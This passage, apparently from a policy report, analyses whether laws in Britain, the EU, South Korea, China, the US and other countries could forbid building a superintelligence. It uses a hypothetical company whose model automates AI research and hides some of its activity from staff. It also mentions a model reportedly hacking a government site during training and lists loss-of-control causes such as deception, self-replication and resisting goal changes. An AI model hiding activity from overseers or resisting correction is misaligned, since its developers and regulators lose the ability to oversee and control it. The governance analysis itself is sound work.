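Regulations could supply the missing thresholds, but a company that stayed under one could still face prosecution, because the thresholds in ControlAI's draft are not conclusive. The draft would still help companies work out which precautions to take. It requires the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. Before making rules on precursor skills, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats the rules address and why they restrict no more than necessary, then review that explanation at least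 every six months.

Another reply is that careful developers need not fear a recklessness test. Under clause 8 of ControlAI's draft, a person who did not intend to build a superintelligence is guilty only if there was a substantial risk that they would build one or help to build one, and they ignored that risk or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. The court must consider precautions, warnings and how foreseeable the risk was. However, the draft presumes a substantial risk wherever the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, so the criminal test also depends on the vague word "material". Reason sees the recklessness standard as part of the problem, because the American bill would punish reckless as well as intentional violations.

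Expert boards could settle borderline cases, such as whether automatic tuning of a model amounts to automated research. The Sanders–Casar summary promises independent scientific advice, but a cabinet department would make the decisions. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that such a department would become politicised. ControlAI's draft relies on the judgement of "a person with relevant expertise" but does not specify whose opinion prevails when two such people disagree. Such disagreements would be common because researchers differ widely on what current models can do.

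### Definitions that apply too late

A narrower definition would exempt more harmless work, but it might not apply until a system was already dangerous. Clause 3 shows this problem most clearly, because a system that can neutralise the police, the intelligence services and the army can also defeat the officials who have proved that it can.

The comparison with human ability can fail in the same way. A system might be far better than any person at hacking and designing viruses but worse than people in most other fields. It could be extremely dangerous without exceeding human performance "across most domains". The sponsors' alternative test, the power to destroy or disempower humanity, would cover it only if someone could establish in time that it had that power.

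S. 2938 bars developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in the testing programme, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to the system outside the developer's custody. Its summary describes no ban on training a superintelligence or using it internally. The kill switch amendment would apply even later, because it concerns shutting down data centres once an emergency exists.

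LawAI argues that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists to build the institutions that could oversee it, because building them takes years. A legal definition of superintelligence has the same problem, since officials need time to write tests, hire people who can run them and gain access to unreleased models. If the definition depends on a finished superintelligence, officials have no deadline for doing this work before one appears.

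The best argument for precursors and compute thresholds, despite their breadth, is that they let a government act early. A compute threshold applies without any evidence that a particular system is dangerous. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if the developer has broken no law. A direction could stop the work for up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after a review and a statement to Parliament.

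The word "approaching" lets officials act before the danger arrives, but requires them to forecast how quickly a skill will improve. Forecasts based on benchmarks have far overstated what AI could do in real work at Google and OpenAI. A Home Secretary who relied on similar forecasts could halt a project years before it became dangerous.

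## Countries with general AI rules or none

Fewer than one country in five has a comprehensive national law on AI, and most of those laws govern particular uses, such as hiring, policing or making fake videos. A company could obey most of them while trying to build a superintelligence. The United Kingdom has neither a comprehensive AI law nor a law on frontier models, although it is home to a leading AI developer and one of the best-known institutes for testing frontier models.

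### How many countries have an AI law

*AI legislation*, an early 2026 ranking by the technology review website Comparitech, covers 178 countries. It lists 33 with comprehensive AI laws. Of these, 27 belong to the European Union and share its AI Act, and the other six include China, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam. Another 47 countries were preparing laws, and the remaining 98 had neither a law nor a draft.

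Comparitech gave each country up to 14 points on 11 measures, such as whether it had a law, a regulator and fines, and whether it protected people against bias and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). None of the measures concerns how capable a model is, and those that touch on training concern only copyright and the environment. Denmark, France and Greece came first with 13 points each. One of Greece's points came from a 2022 law on the use of AI in decisions about staff.

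The count is only a rough guide. It includes China, although *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, finds that China has no single AI law and has halted work on one. It also includes El Salvador, where a legislator has complained that only one provision of the law deals with the ethical use of AI. The ranking is also inconsistent. Its key findings state that no country has addressed the environmental impact of AI, yet EU members get a point for doing so.

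Comparitech doesn't separate the other 98 countries into those with a strategy or guidelines and those with nothing. The OECD's list of policy initiatives can't be used to separate them either, because it covers only 70 jurisdictions, fewer than the 80 countries that Comparitech lists as having a law or a draft. Both kinds exist. Switzerland has had an AI strategy since 2020 but has no AI statute, while CADE describes Mexico as having neither a single AI law nor a fully established national strategy.

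A country without an AI statute can still have binding rules that apply to AI. The Swiss financial supervisor can revoke the licence of a firm that breaks its rules, including one that gives investment advice by algorithm. Australia's consumer regulator took the travel site Trivago to court over misleading displays of hotel prices. Such laws apply to how a business treats its customers, whatever technology it uses.

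### Eight countries compared

Several countries have drawn on the EU's example. The AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, published at the University of Zurich, trace the Brazilian and Colombian bills to the AI Act. The table below applies the four questions about trigger, stage, power and harm to Brazil, Colombia and six other countries. It leaves out places that already have frontier rules and includes no African or Gulf state, so it can't show how common each approach is worldwide.

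| Country | Legal position | Trigger | Stage | Power to forbid or stop | Loss of control or superhuman ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | AI law in force since January 2026 | Listed uses | Mainly use | Bans some uses, such as social scoring | None reported |
| Vietnam | AI law effective from 1 March 2026 | Risk level of the system | Mainly use | A ministry regulates, with penalties | None reported |
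| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 and still before the lower house in early 2026 | Listed uses | Before and during use | Would ban "excessive risk" systems | None reported |
| Colombia | Government bill of May 2025 | Risk level of the system | Before sale and during use | Would ban manipulative systems and social scoring | None reported |
| Türkiye | Draft bill of June 2024 | High-risk uses | Registration | None reported | None reported |
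| Switzerland | No AI statute; changes to sector laws planned | Activity in a regulated sector | Use | Sector regulators' ordinary powers | None reported |
| Australia | No AI statute, by a decision of December 2025 | Conduct covered by existing law | Use | Existing regulators' ordinary powers | None reported |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute; cyber security bill pending | Particular harms, such as intimate deepfakes | Use, and after an incident | No power to halt a model's deployment | An amendment to the pending bill covers loss of control of AI agents |

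### Two laws applied to a superintelligence project

Kazakhstan's law bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, detects their emotions without consent or scores their social behaviour. It also requires labels on AI-generated video, audio and images, and gives people a right to know when AI makes decisions about them. Comparitech finds the law similar in principle to the EU's but less detailed, which leaves more room for interpretation.

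Suppose the invented company that spends a year automating its own research were based in Kazakhstan. Copyright holders could forbid it to train on their works, so it might have to remove some data in January. Its systems would have to meet energy efficiency requirements, although Comparitech found no indication of what they are. In May it would have to tell job applicants that a model had ranked them. Nothing in Comparitech's account of the law applies to the automated research that begins in March or to the model's hidden activity in August. The copyright and energy rules affect training, but only to protect authors and save electricity. The company could follow all of these rules and still start training the successor in October.

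Brazil's bill has more steps, starting with a preliminary assessment that every AI system would undergo. If a system turned out to be high-risk, the company would notify a public authority and carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment" under the authority's guidance. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and critical infrastructure. People affected by AI would gain the right to have its decisions explained and to contest them, and a special liability rule would cover damage that AI causes.

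Under this bill the company would have to assess its hiring system in May, and anyone harmed by the model could sue afterwards. AI research isn't among the high-risk uses that the AI Policy Observatory lists. But the authority could revise the lists, including the list of excessive-risk systems that nobody may use in Brazil. In principle, officials could add automated AI research to that list without returning to Congress. The list otherwise covers systems that harm particular people, such as social scoring, so a company would have good reason to challenge the addition in court.

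The Brazilian bill could also change before it becomes law, and it would not take effect until a year after the president signed it. Some critics already consider it too restrictive for a country that lags in AI research, so a ban on a type of research would probably meet strong resistance.

Governments often exempt themselves from these laws. Comparitech found exceptions for military use in 29 of the 33 countries with comprehensive laws, and Vietnam's law doesn't apply to AI used for security. A state that built a superintelligence for its armed forces might therefore be exempt even from the rules on labels and impact assessments.

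### Australia's decision against an AI act

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. It offered three ways to introduce them: adapt existing regulations, pass a framework law and amend other statutes to match, or pass a new AI act for the whole economy. CADE reports that the proposals had a separate category for more advanced or unpredictable systems that could cause large-scale harm, and that enforcement could include licensing and approval in advance. If Australia had applied licensing to that category, it would have had something close to a rule on frontier AI.

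On 2 December 2025 the Australian government chose a National AI Plan instead of regulation of high-impact AI. CADE's overview, written before that decision, describes Australia as moving steadily towards such regulation. The plan aims to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For safety it relies on an AI Safety Institute, guidance and changes to existing privacy, consumer, copyright and online safety laws. The guardrails remain in a voluntary standard.

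According to the AI Policy Observatory, the Australian government chose to update its existing laws rather than pass technology-specific ones. It also emphasised that Australia imports AI systems and components, and so has an interest in global standards and in laws compatible with those of other countries. An Australian act would have little power over a training run in the United States, but a model can harm a country that has not imported it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website while it was still in training.

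### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In October 2025, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, a profile of Kanishka Narayan, still referred to a forthcoming AI bill. A Commons committee found in November 2026 that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

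Britain legislates against particular uses of AI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalls banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The government has preferred guidance for broader risks. The law firm TLT (2026) describes a new toolkit for public bodies, which sorts AI risks into nine categories, as a further sign that policymakers favour practical tools over AI-specific regulation.

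In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, and peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The other half of the problem in the title is British firms' reliance on foreign technology. By 8 October, ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

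The government announced its measures four days later. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that autonomous systems could evade human oversight. It promises to extend two pilot projects in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems, and to "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Officials would also prepare for incidents involving AI agents and look at ways to identify and report near misses.

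Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that even the incident reports might come only from the hospitals and utilities that were attacked. Her criticism was accurate at the time, though the government put forward an amendment a week later.

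In his speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. A company could follow that advice and still use the system internally. He also said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because the state lacked the means to enforce its laws on child labour. The comparison is awkward for his government because Britain now has more than a hundred technical experts in its AI Security Institute but no frontier law for them to enforce.

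### The AI Security Institute's lack of powers

The AI Security Institute, or AISI, was founded in 2023 and tests frontier models, often before their release. It has an international reputation, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". The committee found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or learn of incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

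This arrangement's weakness had become obvious in September. Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* recounts a letter in which AISI confirmed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Narayan then lobbied the American government and the companies. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called this a reversal of a White House ban.

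Later that month the government promised AISI another £120 million. The money will pay for more tests, but it gives AISI no right to see a model that a company or foreign government wants to withhold.

Parliament could create such a right by making tests a condition of doing business in Britain. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. They might respond by releasing their models late in Britain or not at all. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites Centre for the Governance of AI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith uses the figures to warn against regulatory friction. A legislator could equally find them reassuring, since the EU has binding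 rules on general-purpose models and its figure is only four percentage points higher than Britain's.

Google DeepMind is different because its head office is in London. A British access law could cover research its staff do there, even if Google never sold the resulting model in Britain. The company could move the work abroad, but that would be much harder than delaying a release.

### The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

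The bill's main purpose is to protect essential services, such as health, energy and water, from cyber attacks. It would extend existing security rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting the industry.

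Commentators disagree about how much power this would give the government. Smith reads the clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. For example, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a much narrower clause, which would let the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Any reporting of near misses would be voluntary. The MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

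Neither writer is neutral. Smith worries about losing access to American models, and Miller's firm monitors AI agents. They may also be stressing different parts of the same scheme, since Smith is concerned with who the bill could cover and Miller with what would prompt the government to act. The minister's reply suggests that the government had not worked out how the clause would apply.

Even on Smith's reading, the invented company would largely escape the bill. It supplies nothing to anyone, so it couldn't be a critical supplier. If it ran its own large data centre in Britain, the bill might require it to protect the building's systems against attack and report any serious breach. When staff found in August that the model was hiding some of its activity, the government could ask questions under Miller's version only if the loss of control had already caused an incident. The training and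 the automated research would be legal throughout.

The amendment is still notable because it would make a British statute cover loss of control of AI agents. In early December, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming", which suggests it had not yet become law.

### The committee's ten gaps and the prime minister's response

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Several match questions in the table, including those about the stage at which rules apply and the power to stop an activity. The committee found insufficient controls on training, internal deployment and containment, and it found that officials can't restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also found no mandatory incident reporting, no agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, no statutory right of access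 to models and too little protection for whistleblowers.

If Parliament filled all ten gaps, Britain would have a much stronger frontier rule than California's, but it is less certain that it would have a superintelligence rule. This is because the committee describes the missing power to stop as a power over deployment, and controls on training could range from safety procedures to a ban. The committee recommends combining several approaches, including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and criminal penalties for misuse.

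MPs debated the risks of AI on 19 November. Ten days later, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that, on the current course, AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. AISI called this conclusion highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He also told them that the speed and nature of a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions pointed to the use of AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

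Prime Minister Burnham now says that AI systems able to build themselves without human control would be a dangerous tipping point. Alex Sobel makes a similar case for his bill to ban superintelligence, but Burnham's government opposes that bill, and Burnham's own proposals rely on persuasion. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham also asked AI companies to be transparent about the risks and offered them AISI's help with independent tests, but they can decline both.

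## Frontier rules in the European Union, South Korea and China

The European Union and South Korea have laws in force that place duties on developers once a model's training compute passes a set level. China mainly regulates the services that companies offer to the public, and can keep a service off the market until the service passes a security assessment. None of the three gives officials an express power to forbid training a superintelligence. The EU comes closest, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, its executive body, has been able to demand access to a frontier model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and request the model's withdrawal from the market.

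### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models applies however customers use the models. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Most developers of such models have fairly light duties, which mainly concern documentation and copyright.

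Heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The act defines systemic risk as the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

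Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut it by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may need that power more often as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

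The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so through delegated regulation, without a new statute. The figure was still 10^25 in July 2026, when the EU amended other parts of the act. Those amendments, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission's powers over frontier models took effect a week later as planned.

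### Notification, evaluation and incident reports

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the two weeks will usually start when they learn that they will meet the condition. The invented company that automates its own research trains its model with 2 × 10^26 operations over January and February. At a steady pace it would pass 10^25 on the third day, but it would have known this when it booked the chips. If the act applied to the company, the Commission should hear of the project before training began or very soon afterwards. If the company didn't notify the Commission, the Commission could designate the model once it found out.

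The developer then has four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
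- It must protect the model and the hardware behind it against attack.

The duty to reduce risks covers development, so a developer can't wait until release to look for them. But the developer runs its own evaluations and doesn't need an official's approval to continue training or put the model on sale.

### The Code of Practice on loss of control

The four duties are short and general, and developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to work out what the duties require. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it meets the duties by other adequate means.

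According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems among the possible causes of loss of control.

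Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to look for an ability that the American ban bill would make illegal.

The risk assessment applies to each major decision, such as a large training run or a release, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A signatory identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Pistillo quotes the Code's commitment to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable.

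Read literally, this commits a signatory to stop developing a model if it can't reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. However, the signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether the model meets them. A company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. The AI Office can question that judgement, but it would have to understand an unfinished model well enough to contradict the people building it.

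Before a signatory to the EU's code of practice puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report on the risks and its safeguards. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists deadlines for reporting incidents, which are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would seem to fall under the five-day deadline. California's frontier statute allows 15 days for most incidents.

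Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer had signed. A company that doesn't sign must still meet all the act's duties if it puts a frontier model on the EU market.

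### Whether the act covers training and internal use

A company that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties well before the sale. The act covers risks from development, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle". It is much less clear what duties a company has if it keeps the model for itself. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on each side.

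The EU AI Act arguably covers AI systems that a company uses internally, where a system means a model together with the software and tools that let it act. The act applies to a company that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its engineers in Paris an internal research agent seems to meet that definition.

For models on their own, the act uses a narrower trigger, "placing on the market". Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, a developer that builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Pistillo concludes that most serious internal use would bring the model under the act, because a model needs tools, permissions and computing power to do research. The Commission's guidelines support this conclusion,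 giving use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

Recital 97 also provides that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This is the best argument against his position, but he mentions it only in a footnote. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

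For a commercial developer, this exemption looks weak. If an internal model designs the company's next product, a regulator can argue that the model's work is essential for providing that product. The invented company has a stronger case because it sells nothing, and its automated research in March would probably be exempt. In May, however, it has the model rank job applicants, which affects their rights. The frontier duties might therefore start only then, two months after the model began doing the company's research. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle whether the act means this.

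### How the research exemptions work

The act has two exemptions for research, both reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. One, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when the company starts to use the result, even if only its own staff use it. He finds it unclear which stages of training the exemption covers.

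Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes it difficult for a company that automates AI research to claim this exemption for a general-purpose model, which the company could also use to write contracts or answer customers. A recital to the act, on the Future of Life Institute's website, treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the resulting model or system goes into service or on the market.

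The act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which is more lenient towards controlled scientific experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year than towards work to improve a product or its manufacture. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would be scientific, while finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

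Pistillo recognises that the comparison is only a rough guide. Size is a poor test of what counts as science, since CERN's particle collider is enormous but makes no product. Purpose is also hard to determine, because an AI system might discover a learning method that its developer both publishes and uses in its next model. A company that used a general-purpose model to build a more capable successor for sale would struggle to qualify as doing science under either test.

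### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on frontier models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. It now has exclusive power to enforce them under *Article 88*, and national authorities can only ask it to act. It can demand documents and access to a model. It can also have independent experts evaluate the model on its behalf, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

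Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to comply with the basic duties for general-purpose models. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce that risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that ignores such a request can face a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion. For the invented company, which has no turnover, the limit would be €15 million, far less than the price of the 100,000 chips it used for training. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and let it respond. The Court of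 Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission plans to start with technical dialogue with developers, which it calls "a first tool of choice", and to keep fines and its other formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. This may work well with companies that have signed the Code and want to keep selling in Europe, but a company that sells nothing there has less reason to cooperate.

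Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. The AI Policy Observatory notes that the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. A newer law on defective products covers AI, but it probably would not help anyone before harm has occurred.

The Commission's clearest powers concern the market. Withdrawal and recall take a model away from customers, but the developer can keep using it. The power to request "mitigation measures" is less specific. The Commission could argue that it covers telling a developer to stop using a model for AI research, or even to pause a training run. A developer would probably reply that legislators listed the market restrictions separately and would have mentioned a halt to development if they had wanted one.

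If a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them legally binding. A company that offered to suspend a dangerous project could then face a fine for restarting it. The Commission can't use this power unless the developer makes the offer.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, like the EU's act, contains general AI rules and a frontier rule. The general rules cover "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and medical care, and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

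Article 32, the frontier rule, applies to AI systems whose training compute reaches a level that the government sets by decree. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The decree sets the level at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. To qualify, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, officials said no model yet met these criteria. That may already have changed, because the compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations for one model would use 2 × 10^26 for its successor a year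 later. Companies rarely publish these figures, so outsiders can't easily tell which models qualify.

The penalties are small. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so in December 2026 the frontier duties still carry no financial penalty. Companies that want good relations with the Korean government may comply anyway.

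The ministry's orders would not let it control development. It could order a company that had skipped its risk assessment to carry one out, but the company could then continue training its model regardless of the result.

The act also defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI and provides it to others. The invented company doesn't provide AI to anyone, so it would probably have no duties under Article 32 even though its model used twice the threshold. A company that already sold AI in Korea would find it harder to argue that its internal models were exempt, because the duties cover the whole life cycle.

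### China's binding rules

The Chinese government put a single AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and in *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects*, Deng still thought in early 2025 that it might arrive soon. CADE reports that China has instead kept separate rules for each sector. Neither source describes a duty triggered by training compute, but both were written before the 2026 measures.

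Most of China's binding rules concern services for the public and their possible effect on public opinion. Deng explains that a company must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service has "public opinion or social mobilisation capabilities". The service must first pass a security assessment. If it fails, the company can't launch it or, if it is already running, must correct or remove it. Penalties for breaches range from suspension of the service to criminal charges. Chinese officials can therefore block a launch, whereas in the EU a developer can release a frontier model without permission.

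The assessments are mainly about content. CADE describes requirements from 2024 that cover 31 kinds of risk, such as discrimination, infringement of rights, and material that undermines socialist values. Providers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of their training data, and at least 96% of those items must be free from illegal or unhealthy information. The check affects training but can't reveal whether the finished model will hide its activity from its developer.

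Other rules require labels on AI-generated material and require users of services that create synthetic media to give their real names. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 dealt largely with emotional dependence and would have made providers remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These rules apply to services that imitate a person, so they would not cover a far more capable model that did only AI research.

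The 2023 measures on generative AI exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The invented company would therefore not have to file anything under them, even if its model were improving itself.

Ethics review applies more directly to research. Under measures issued in 2023, institutions that do ethically sensitive research must have an ethics committee and assess the risks. CADE says these requirements apply particularly to work on large language models that could sway social attitudes, and that violations can bring administrative, civil or criminal penalties. A committee could in principle reject a project because people might lose control of the result. But the institution doing the research sets up the committee, and the measures focus more on public opinion than on a model's ability to escape control.

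### China's non-binding frameworks

In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day seek power and compete with people for control. The second edition, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both editions are guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow them.

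China's ethical norms for AI, published in 2021, imposed no penalties of their own, but CADE finds that they guided later legislation. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 goes slightly further by committing the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets general aims for the government but gives frontier developers no specific duty to prevent loss of control.

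### How near each comes to a superintelligence rule

The table covers each jurisdiction's rules for the most capable models or, in China's case, the binding rules most likely to affect them.

| Question | European Union | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, together with advanced technology and serious potential effects | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people; sensitive research for ethics review |
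| At what stage does it bind? | From development if the model is for the EU market; internal use is disputed | The whole life cycle, but only for companies that provide AI to others | Mainly before and after public launch; ethics review applies during research |
| Can a public body forbid or stop the activity? | The Commission can request withdrawal from the market and fine a company that refuses; no express power over training | The ministry can order a company to correct a breach; no power to halt development as such | Officials can block or suspend a public service; no express power over frontier training |
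| Does it name loss of control or superhuman ability? | The Code names loss of control | Not as a trigger; the duties concern safety risks in general | Only in non-binding frameworks |

The EU would need the fewest changes to turn its frontier rule into a superintelligence rule. Legislators could state that the act covers internal use and add suspending development to the measures the Commission can request. The provision would meet the definition if the Commission could then suspend a project because of the danger of superintelligence. The maximum fine for companies without revenue would also have to rise, because €15 million would hardly deter a well-funded one.

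South Korea would have to extend its definition of a developer to companies that don't release their models, give the ministry the power to halt development, and raise its fines greatly. A lower compute threshold would bring more models under the act, but on its own it would only produce more risk assessments.

China already makes companies pass an assessment before launch. To stop a superintelligence, it would also have to require approval before training, and officials would have to judge a model's capabilities instead of the content it might produce. The government may be able to halt a company's project without such a law, through its wider influence over business. But that would depend on a political decision at the time, and developers and foreign governments would have no published rule from which to predict it.

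## Frontier rules in the United States

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, but the country's only binding rules on frontier models come from individual states. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary tests and promises. None of the state laws expressly allows officials to stop a company from training or releasing a model on the grounds that it is dangerous.

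An American state can regulate companies that do business there unless federal law overrides it. Several leading developers are based in California, and its legislature acted while Congress was still arguing about how much state law a national statute should replace. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated on 3 August, shows only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without the subject's consent. The Trump administration has treated heavy regulation as a threat to American leadership in AI.

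State laws can still change what a company does everywhere, because a developer is unlikely to run separate safety programmes for California and Texas. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

### In force: California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 was the country's first frontier safety law.

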